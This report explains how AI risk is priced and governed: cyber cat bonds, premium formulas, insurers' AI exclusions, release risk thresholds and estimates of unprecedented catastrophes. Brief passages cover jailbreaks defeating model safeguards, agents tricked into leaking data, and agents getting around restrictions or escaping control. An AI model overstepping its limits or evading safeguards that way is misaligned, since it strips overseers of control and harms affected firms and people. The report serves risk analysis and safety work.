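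In July 2026, the investment manager Man Group said that this structure and the bonds' high attachment points should give "meaningful insulation" from the turbulence that Mythos-class models may bring (Artemis, 2026). Man Group has an interest in this claim. According to Bloomberg's *Man Group Sees Cyber Risk as ‘Peak Peril’ in Cat-Bond Market* (2025), it had described cyber bonds as an investment opportunity a year earlier and predicted that cyber would become one of the market's largest risks.

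The argument holds for a rise in separate, moderate attacks. Suppose a bond covers $200 million of losses above $500 million from any one event. Investors would lose the whole $200 million if a single event cost the insurer $700 million, but nothing if seven unrelated attacks cost it $100 million each. None of the seven would reach the $500 million threshold, so the insurer would bear the full $700 million.

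A high attachment point protects investors much less if AI makes very large events more common. If the yearly chance of reaching the attachment point rises from 1% to 2%, investors will still usually be repaid, but their expected loss roughly doubles. The parties could also disagree over what counts as one event, for instance when AI agents use the same flaw to attack hundreds of firms over several weeks.

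Losses from the Microsoft 365 outage were far below the bonds' attachment points, but an outage of that size is weak evidence about a large AI-assisted attack. The bonds are also small relative to the risk. *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that Beazley aims to raise at least $200 million with its latest offering, about 0.4% of a $46 billion loss.

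A bond covering the failure of an AI model would need a trigger that investors and insurers both accept. Leung and colleagues point out that an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not track insured losses closely. If the bond paid out only after a 24-hour outage, an insurer would receive nothing for large claims caused by a faulty update that never took the model offline.

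## Turning an estimate into a premium, a limit or an exclusion

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, the cost of the capital it holds against a bad year, and its expenses. When one AI failure can hit many firms at once, holding that capital can cost several times as much as the expected claims. An insurer may therefore refuse to cover a loss even if it can estimate the average cost quite well.

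### From expected loss to premium

Investors who supply an insurer's capital could lose it in a bad year, so they want a return. If that return costs *c* per dollar of capital each year and expenses take a share *e* of the premium, then

premium = (expected loss + c × capital) / (1 − e)

One simple way to set the capital is to subtract the expected loss from the 1-in-200-year loss. In the earlier example, an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the 1-in-200-year total is about $19 million, so the insurer needs $9 million of capital, which costs $0.9 million a year at 10%. Adding this cost to the expected loss gives a premium of $10,900 per firm before expenses.

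If half of each firm's risk comes from a shared failure, the 1-in-200-year total loss is about $500 million. The insurer then needs $490 million of capital, which costs $49 million a year, so the premium before expenses is $59,000 per firm. With expenses at 30% of the premium, each firm would pay about $84,300, compared with $15,600 if losses were independent.

One portfolio is more expensive only because of what its firms have in common, not because any firm in it is more likely to have a loss. If the firms were spread over ten AI models that fail independently, the 1-in-200-year total would be about $60 million and the premium before expenses about $15,000.

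The premium also depends heavily on the estimated chance of the shared failure, which is 1% a year here. At 0.4%, the failure is too rare to affect the 1-in-200-year loss, and the premium before expenses drops to about $7,600, even though a failure would still cost $500 million. If the insurer based its capital on tail value at risk instead, the premium would be about $47,000. Insurers can't determine from claims records how rare the failure is, so an insurer's choice of risk measure may affect the premium more than its claims do.

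### What deductibles, limits and exclusions change

These are the premiums before expenses for the 1,000 firms with a shared failure, under different contracts:

| Contract | Expected claims per firm | Cost of capital per firm | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $10,000 | $49,000 | $59,000 |
| Firm bears the first $100,000 | $9,000 | $44,100 | $53,100 |
| Insurer pays at most $250,000 per firm | $2,500 | $12,250 | $14,750 |
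| Insurer pays at most $50 million for one shared failure | $5,500 | $4,700 | $10,200 |
| Shared failure excluded | $5,000 | $700 | $5,700 |

The $250,000 limit lowers the premium, but each dollar of cover costs 5.9 cents, the same as under full cover. Excluding the shared failure halves the expected claims and cuts the premium by 90%, but leaves each firm with a 0.5% yearly chance of an uninsured $1 million loss. Under the $50 million cap, 500 firms hit by a shared failure would receive about $100,000 each, a tenth of what they lost.

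Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream AI providers for now, while covering other AI losses explicitly. The calculation above supports that advice from an insurer's point of view. However, the exclusion would leave the firms to bear the loss they can do least to prevent.

Deductibles work best against frequent small errors, which cost a lot to process as claims. But the contract has to define when several errors count as one claim. Suppose a faulty update causes ten errors of $20,000 each, and the deductible is $25,000 per claim. If each error is a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing. If all ten count as a single $200,000 claim, it pays $175,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify the common factor that links losses, which might be a model version or a single instruction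 given to many agents.

### Pricing before claims exist

An insurer with no claims record can still test the AI. Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" and adjusting the price for the system's design and safeguards. Suppose an agent that pays invoices makes 20 harmful errors in 10,000 realistic test runs, and a customer's usage logs record 50,000 payments a year. The insurer should expect about 100 errors a year. If human reviewers catch 90% of them and one in 20 of the rest leads to a claim, the insurer should expect 0.5 claims a year. The agent's permissions limit the size of each loss. If it needs approval to pay more than $50,000, it can't lose more than that in one unapproved payment. With an average claim of $30,000, the expected annual loss is $15,000, or 30 cents per payment.

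Chance alone gives the test result a 95% range of roughly 12 to 31 errors, which implies an expected loss between about $9,000 and $23,000. The other inputs are probably less certain. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors instead of 90%, the expected loss doubles.

Tests are much less useful for rare disasters. If 3,000 runs produce no disastrous errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about one in 1,000. At 50,000 payments a year, that could still mean 50 disastrous errors a year. Insurers can learn more about such errors by checking what the agent has permission to do.

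As claims arrive, the insurer can use the credibility formula to blend them with the test-based estimate. If it gives the tests as much weight as two years of claims, and two claims arrive in the first year, the estimate rises from 0.5 claims a year to 1.0. If the customer switches to a new AI model, both the tests and the claims come from a system no longer in use.

Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, argue for assessing the whole workflow, including its data, instructions and connections to other software, and reviewing it after every change. Assessing the workflow makes sense, since the same model could draft emails for one customer and move money for another. The article also proposes premiums that rise with usage and discounts for firms that can show good governance, testing and monitoring. But it gives no figures for how much any of these practices reduces losses, so an insurer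 would have to guess the size of the discount.

Competition could also undermine the approach. techUK (2026), the British technology trade association, says many cyber insurance buyers chose insurers that did little to scrutinize their security. A careful AI insurer might lose customers to a careless one until the careless one began receiving claims.

The cheaper ways of assessing a firm don't reveal much about its AI. According to techUK, leading cyber insurers now scan for vulnerabilities instead of relying only on past incidents. An outside scan can find an unpatched server, but it can't show whether an AI agent inside the company has permission to delete a database. Asking whether a firm uses AI hardly helps either, because 88% of organisations say they use it regularly, according to a McKinsey figure cited by Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*.

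Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The gap is weaker evidence of over-optimism than it looks, because the surveys covered different groups and a firm can manage AI risk adequately without having mature governance. An independent test would be better evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk because they lack independent evaluations of models.

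### Guaranteeing performance

Some policies pay out when an AI performs worse than promised. This shortfall is easier to measure than the damage the AI causes. The reinsurer Munich Re sells such guarantees. Examples from the podcast Data Science Conversations include 99.9% performance in detecting credit card fraud and 100% accuracy in finding faults in solar panels.

Suppose a guarantee pays if an AI makes more than ten errors in 10,000 decisions, an accuracy below 99.9%. If the AI's true accuracy is 99.95%, the insurer expects five errors and has a 1.4% chance of paying. If the true accuracy slips to 99.9%, perhaps because customers' behaviour has changed since the AI was trained, the chance of paying rises to 42%. The podcast lists this gradual decline, called drift, among the difficulties of pricing. An insurer can limit its exposure to drift by covering short periods and retesting the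 AI before each one.

The payment under a guarantee may not match the customer's loss. One wrong decision could cost the customer millions without breaching the 99.9% threshold, while eleven harmless errors would trigger a payment.

### Pricing an agent from its logs

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go further and estimate a loss for each task an agent performs. Their unit combines the customer, the task and the trace, which is the log of everything the agent did. The method scores each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly any harm would be attributable to it. Reversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The scores then feed into an expected claim:

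expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is a discount for doubtful attribution, *ρ* is the share of the loss the customer keeps, *S* is the severity, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the limit. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, *v* is 0.8, *ρ* is zero, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $100,000. The insurer would pay $100,000 if the claim succeeded, so the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $1,600.

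Xu and colleagues set the premium by adding a margin to the expected claim, plus a charge proportional to the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. They tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, a flat price differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on logs differed by $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

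Charging every firm the same premium can make a market collapse if the safer firms notice that they are overpaying. Suppose 900 firms each have an expected loss of $5,000 and 100 firms each have one of $55,000. A flat premium of $10,000 covers the total expected loss, but the 900 safer firms pay twice their own. If they leave, the premium has to rise to $55,000 to cover the firms that remain. The Geneva Association found a possible sign of this in a survey, where firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious incidents were more interested in insurance.

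Because no real claims were available, Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" expected claims with their own rules, using the same logs and customer details as the log-based prices. The $569 therefore shows mainly that the prices reproduce those rules. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

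Those losses look far too large. If some customers overpay by $17,000 per task, the flat premium must be at least that much, and an agent that did 1,000 such tasks a year would cost at least $17 million a year to insure. The logs also predict failure only modestly. Given a failed coding task and a successful one, the score ranks the failed one as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 68% for a neural network trained on the same kind of data.

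To prevent losses, one method stopped an agent for review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. On the real logs, it reviewed 19% of tasks and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers left about the same tail risk but reviewed 51% of tasks. These reductions depend on the same assumed losses, but the comparison between the two methods should be less sensitive to them than the premiums are.

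The tail charge doesn't account for shared failures, because it depends only on the losses from one task. In the 1,000-firm example, an equivalent charge for each firm would be the same whether or not the losses had a common cause. Xu and colleagues say that shared failures need separate treatment, such as limits, reinsurance or a public backstop. They also restrict the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, since an agent that can do anything leaves no comparable history.

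### Who covers AI losses now

RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read the policy forms that US insurers file with state regulators and published the results in September 2026. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. An insurer can be in different groups for different types of policy.

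In January 2026, the standard-setting firm Verisk introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI. Insurers use Verisk's standard forms in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many have adopted these clauses. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI and even to a company's statements about it. An executive sued by shareholders for exaggerating the company's AI would have no cover under that wording.

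Munich Re, by contrast, covers losses from causes including hallucination, bias and poor performance. Coalition covers some AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfers involving deepfakes, and the specialists Armilla and AIUC sell standalone AI policies.

According to RAND, most insurers are in the silent group. RAND identified this group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the wording of the exclusions. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports, citing Trout and colleagues, that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent. Nobody can measure that share precisely, because insurers don't record exposure they haven't noticed. AIUC, which led the Trout study, sells explicit AI cover and so benefits if silent cover looks dangerous. The RAND and Trout studies are also not fully independent, since Romanosky co-wrote both.

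Leung and colleagues mapped the market in more detail, with a grid of 55 AI threats against 26 insurance items: 14 products that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. The threats fall into four groups, although different insurers may treat the same threat differently:

| Position | Examples |
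|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | Declining model performance, hallucination, deepfake fraud |
| Silent | AI as the tool behind a loss under an older cyber, crime or directors' policy |
| Excluded | Injury claims arising from generative AI under policies with the Verisk clauses |
| Outside ordinary insurance | Failure of a widely used model, deliberate exaggeration of a firm's AI |

The last group also includes agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out, because an attacker can trick such an agent into leaking the data. Leung and colleagues think improving the controls on these agents should come before insuring them.

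The grid overstates how much cover exists, because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even though the contract might exclude the particular loss. Counting squares would also be misleading, because several of the 55 threats overlap and each row counts equally whether the threat costs firms thousands or billions. The grid is more useful for working out which questions a buyer should ask than for estimating what share of AI losses insurers would pay.

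### Pricing silent cover

Silent cover has an expected cost even if the insurer charges no premium for it. Suppose a policyholder has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 million AI loss, and the insurer thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would make it pay. The expected claim is $3,000 per policy per year. If every loss also led to $100,000 in legal costs, the total would be $3,500.

But policies often share the same wording, so one ruling could decide most of the disputes. The insurer would then owe either about $5 million a year or almost nothing, plus legal costs. RAND's list of ways AI losses can accumulate includes a similar danger that Hinton calls a "legal shock", in which a court ruling or enforcement action makes a widespread AI practice grounds for claims against many companies at once.

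After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, Lloyd's required property policies to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly, as Leung and colleagues recount. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* predicts a similar change for AI across many types of policy. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a deadline for ending silent AI cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses explicitly. That would reduce disputes, but many insurers would probably meet the deadline by excluding AI.

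An exclusion can create disputes because most firms use AI regularly, so after almost any loss, insurers and policyholders could argue over whether AI caused it. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money from selling cover, but Doyle's point is sound for any exclusion that depends on proving what AI contributed.

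Public records are of little help in pricing the cover that an exclusion removes. In the databases that RAND examined, 84% of 713 generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60% of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Companies that only use AI are the main customers for AI insurance, but they barely appear in these records, as Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

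Sources disagree even on the number of lawsuits. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US cases from 2020 to 2025, nearly three times the number in RAND's database. An insurer's expected loss would differ by the same factor depending on which list it used to estimate claim frequency.

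### Is AI risk insurable?

The Geneva Association judges generative AI against standard insurability criteria and finds three main problems: the largest possible losses are too big, average losses are high, and customers know more about their risk than insurers do. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that most insurers have decided, at least for now, that they can't insure AI liability. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this could hurt businesses that want to use AI.

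Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, expect these fears to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026), they point out that policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that insurers have begun to offer small amounts of explicit AI cover. Cyber insurance started in the same way and is now a thriving business.

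According to techUK, past cyber incidents still have limited predictive value after 15 to 20 years of data. Yet US cyber insurers paid out only 53% of their premiums in claims in 2025. Insurers evidently don't need accurate long-range forecasts if they can cap each policy and change the price every year. This weakens the argument that AI is uninsurable because it changes too fast, although an insurer can still lose a lot of money in one year.

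But insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyberattacks, according to the regulators' estimate mentioned earlier. If AI insurance develops as cyber insurance did, it could be profitable and still leave most of the damage uninsured. Abraham and Sharkey's view of the market could then be correct, and so could Allen's concern about the gap in cover.

The evidence that insurers are withdrawing is also incomplete. An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and RAND couldn't tell how many policies contain one. Demand for AI insurance is also uncertain at the prices insurers might need to charge. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI, but that doesn't show they would pay $59,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

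So the dispute is partly about which losses people have in mind. Insurers can probably cover separate errors by agents with narrow jobs, because they can test the agents, cap the payments and spread the risk over many customers. A failure that hits many users of the same model at once is much harder to insure at a price customers will accept. Some losses may be too large for the industry to insure at any price. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance available, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

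Trout and colleagues think that explicit cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and catastrophe models. A simulation by Xu and colleagues suggests how much the cost of capital will matter. Every task was worth insuring when there was no charge for tail risk, but only 51.5% were at the highest charge tested. At that same charge, the share was 67.5% if the insurer could also stop risky actions before they caused a loss.

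## Using risk estimates to decide whether to release an AI model

Unlike an insurer, which can cap what it pays, a developer that releases an AI model can't cap the damage other people do with it, so it has to decide beforehand how much risk to accept. Most developers rely on a capability threshold, which requires stronger safeguards once a model can do some dangerous task. A risk threshold instead limits the expected harm from a release, or the probability of a given harm.

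### What each threshold requires

To apply a capability threshold, a developer needs a test and a pass mark. If the threshold is breaking into a simulated company network without help, testers have the model attempt this and count how often it succeeds. To apply a risk threshold of $25 million a year, the developer also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed, how much damage they would do and how much safeguards would hinder them.

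Estimating risk is worth the extra work because models with the same test score can carry very different risks. Anyone can misuse a model that is free to download, while criminals would find it much harder to get access to a model restricted to fifty vetted security firms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses. To keep the added losses below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release.

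These figures rest mostly on the researchers' assumptions, including a baseline of $500 billion that could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even a $100 billion baseline gives about $14 billion of added harm, but the other assumptions could also be wrong.

Anterola and colleagues don't propose a dollar limit for releases. Their lowest proposed threshold is based on capability, and a model crosses it by completing a 32-step simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero. But with their statistical method, a single success always puts that limit above zero, so one lucky run is still enough to cross the threshold. The test can also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row.

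### What developers and laws require

OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is worded as a risk threshold but gives no number. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten runs, and OpenAI applied the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic still limited early access to vetted organisations, so although the two companies had made different commitments, one was not necessarily more careful than the other.

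Some frameworks include numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that the AI company Magic uses a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks as a threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 10% for expressing risk tolerance with probabilities.

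Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets an acceptable probability for catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues describe both laws as requiring developers to address risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The $1 billion threshold is the same whether such a loss has a 10% or a 0.1% chance of happening in a year. SB 53 also counts only damage from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated $2 million frauds wouldn't reach its threshold.

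California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their risk thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no limit common to all developers. The Berkeley paper overstates the law by describing it as requiring measurable risk thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

The EU comes closer to requiring a risk estimate. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must define risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, forecast when their models will reach the next tier, and carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. But according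 to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers can express the probability and severity of harm in words, so none of these rules requires a numerical risk estimate.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, and they needed probabilities to do so.

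The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, used event trees to follow an accident forward from the first failure, and fault trees to work backward from a failed safety system to its possible causes. A review panel found in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in January 1979.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of equipment failures and human errors. WASH-1400 had found that seemingly minor failures like these contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on. The accident supported WASH-1400's account of what causes accidents, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that it validated this kind of modelling. But a single accident couldn't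 confirm the study's probabilities, because the top of the 95% range for the underlying rate was still about 220 times the bottom.

The commission later adopted a benchmark that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. For a country with 100 reactors, that limit equals an average of one such accident per century.

### Where the analogy fails

Nobody can confirm a rate that low by watching one reactor, but engineers can test its parts. Suppose the core overheats only if two pumps fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Engineers can estimate the 1% from a few thousand pump tests, but they also have to check for anything that could disable both pumps at once, such as a flood.

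If an AI model has two safeguards that each stop 99% of harmful requests, multiplying their failure rates suggests that one harmful request in 10,000 gets through. But attackers can search for a request that defeats both safeguards, use it thousands of times and share it with others. Touzet and colleagues also point out that a model has no components that engineers can test separately, and that its range of uses is too wide for anyone to list every credible accident.

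The nuclear precedent therefore supports writing down assumptions and finding the weakest steps more than it supports trusting a figure like 1 in 10,000. Reactor operators also had decades to collect data on similar equipment, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

### Combining probabilities with fixed requirements

Touzet and colleagues reviewed risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilities with fixed requirements, in different proportions. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for its core certification, because nobody can verify them.

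Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. No fixed requirement in the other industries achieves that, since an aircraft that passes the engine test can still crash for another reason. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't currently prove that an AI model has zero probability of causing these harms, and call for research into models whose safety can be proved.

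In the meantime, regulators could set narrower requirements that developers can test. For example, a developer might have to show that it can cut off all access to a model within 24 hours. This could be checked with a drill, without estimating how often an emergency will occur.

### The Berkeley paper's phishing case

The Berkeley paper criticises existing cyber thresholds for treating risk as yes-or-no and for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". It proposes estimating the chance of crossing a threshold with a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses, and updating the estimate as evidence arrives.

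The paper uses phishing as its example. Its network links attackers' abilities, such as writing convincing messages, to defences such as email filters, and ends with the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The paper describes what evidence could inform each part but doesn't calculate a final risk.

Some of the evidence it cites is enough for a rough calculation. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. These are the expected clicks from 1,000 messages, assuming the filter works equally well outside the experiment:

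| Type of phishing | Recipients with the AI filter | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 120 |
| AI-written | None | 540 |
| AI-written | 80% | 120 |
| AI-written | All | 15 |

If four in five recipients had the filter, AI-written phishing would get no more clicks than ordinary phishing does without the filter. A threshold based only on how persuasive the model is would not account for this effect. But the calculation overstates the filter's benefit, because criminals would rewrite their messages until they got through. It also assumes that the number of messages stays the same, although AI makes them cheaper to send.

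### From safeguard tests to reduced misuse

A release decision also depends on how much harm the model's safeguards prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes a way to estimate this. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the model to answer them despite the safeguards. The developer records how long this takes and adds the time that a real user would lose to account bans.

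The next step is to estimate how many people give up because of the delay. Let *a* be the number of attempts at serious harm per year, *D* the damage per success, *f(t)* the distribution of time people are willing to spend and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected annual harm is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards delay success. If a person needs time *w* to do the work with an unprotected model and extra time *E* to get past the safeguards, then

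p_protected(w + E) = p_unprotected(w)

Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year, and safeguards double the time they need. Someone who spends eight weeks then has the same chance of success as someone who spends four weeks with an unprotected model. If two weeks with an unprotected model give a 2% chance, the results might be:

| Time a person will spend | People | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
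|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 weeks | 30 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 16 weeks | 10 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| **Expected successes** | | **1.6** | **8.0** | **3.7** |

Safeguards reduce the number of successes AI adds each year from 6.4 to 2.1, a cut of about two thirds. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link between tests and risk as a way to set deployment thresholds.

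The method works better for attacks by lone novices than for attacks by criminal gangs. If a gang spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, and then makes 200 attacks, the safeguards delay each attack by an average of only 12 minutes. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, but one person can publish a jailbreak that others can then use.

Developers therefore have to keep testing after release. In one of the paper's simulations, a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted before then. The risk rose slowly because each attempt took a long time. Developers would have little time to respond to phishing, where an attack can succeed within minutes.

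### A worked release decision

The cyberattack modelled earlier costs $40 million a year without AI and $99 million with it. Suppose a regulator allows a release to add at most $25 million a year, and the developer estimates that its safeguards remove half of the $59 million increase. The remaining $29.5 million exceeds the limit, so the regulator would not allow the release. The safeguards would have to remove about 58% of the increase (1 − 25/59) to meet the limit.

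The developer can't know the exact share. Suppose the true value could be up to 20 percentage points above or below the estimate, with every value in that range equally likely:

| Estimated share removed | Expected added harm | Chance that added harm exceeds $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $29.5 million | 69% |
| 60% | $23.6 million | 44% |
| 75% | $14.8 million | 7% |

At 60%, the result depends on how the regulator words the limit. The model passes if expected harm must stay below $25 million, but fails if the developer must be 90% confident of staying below it. Under the stricter rule, the developer could pass by improving safeguards or running tests that narrow the range.

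These ranges leave out the possibility that the safeguards fail completely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, at the start of the year, someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats them. If the safeguards are otherwise 60% effective, the expected added harm rises from $23.6 million to $25.4 million, and the model now fails both rules. If the developer can fix the safeguards or cut off access within a month, it rises only to $23.7 million, and the model passes the rule based on expected harm. A developer can't limit the harm this way once people have downloaded the model, because it can't take back their copies.

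The $59 million increase is uncertain too. In the earlier example where all four factors rise together, the loss with AI is $164 million, and the safeguards would have to remove 80% of the increase. A developer that tested its safeguards thoroughly but accepted the $59 million estimate without question could easily approve a model that should fail.

### Who should set the limit

A developer shouldn't set its own risk limit, because it earns money from a release while other people bear most of the damage. A developer with a strict limit may also lose customers to one with a looser limit. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. The Berkeley paper also describes the definition of intolerable risk as a question for society rather than a statistical one. Elected governments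 have the best claim to set the limit, and they should set it before they know which models would exceed it.

Whoever sets a loss limit also has to decide what it covers. Suppose each release may add up to $25 million in annual losses, and five models come out in turn, each adding $20 million compared with the one before. Every release meets the limit, but annual losses rise from $40 million to $140 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide such an increase. Comparing every model with a world without AI would reveal it, but could also block a model that adds almost no harm because criminals already have an equally capable one. A regulator could therefore limit both the harm each release adds and the total from all models.

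A limit on harm also doesn't account for benefits. A model that adds $29.5 million in losses might save firms $100 million by finding security flaws before criminals do. A regulator could count those savings, but it would need to hold the evidence for them to the same standard as the evidence of harm. The firms that benefit also may not be the ones that suffer the attacks.

A model whose estimated risk is under the limit may still be worth making safer. Aviation authorities use the principle that operators should keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By this principle, the developer should still add a $1 million safeguard if it would prevent another $10 million in expected losses.

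## Estimating AI catastrophes that have never happened

No insurer has claims data on an epidemic started with AI's help, or on an AI system that escaped human control and killed many people. An estimator can still put an upper limit on the probability of such an event, break the event into steps that are easier to estimate, or ask experts. These catastrophes may account for most of the expected loss from AI, but the estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

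### What an empty record shows

If an event has probability *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, an empty record rules out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining value is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% after ten years. A century without the event lowers the limit to 3%. It would take about 3,000 years to show that the yearly probability is below 0.1%.

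To get an estimate instead of a limit, we have to say what we believed before seeing the record, and that belief almost entirely determines the answer. If we thought every annual probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe give an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%. If we started from about 0.1% and held that belief as firmly as if it came from 1,000 years of data, the estimate stays at about 0.1%.

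These calculations also assume that the annual rate of catastrophes stays constant. If the rate had doubled every year, ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with a probability as high as 78% in the tenth year. The record is even less informative about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to examine a record that included it.

### Near misses, reference classes and scenario trees

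Actuaries can count near misses even when no catastrophe has happened. Suppose AI developers report ten incidents a year in which an AI agent gets around a restriction before staff stop it. If one in 10,000 such incidents became a catastrophe instead of being stopped, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.1%. The ten incidents come from reports, but the one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption because nobody has observed it. Near misses are more useful for finding out which safeguard stopped the incident and whether any others would have worked.

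A reference class is a group of past events that resemble the one in question. For bioterrorism, an estimator could use past biological attacks, or all attempted mass murders by people with scientific training. Biological attacks are a closer match, but there have been very few. The second group is larger, but most of the perpetrators never tried to make a biological weapon.

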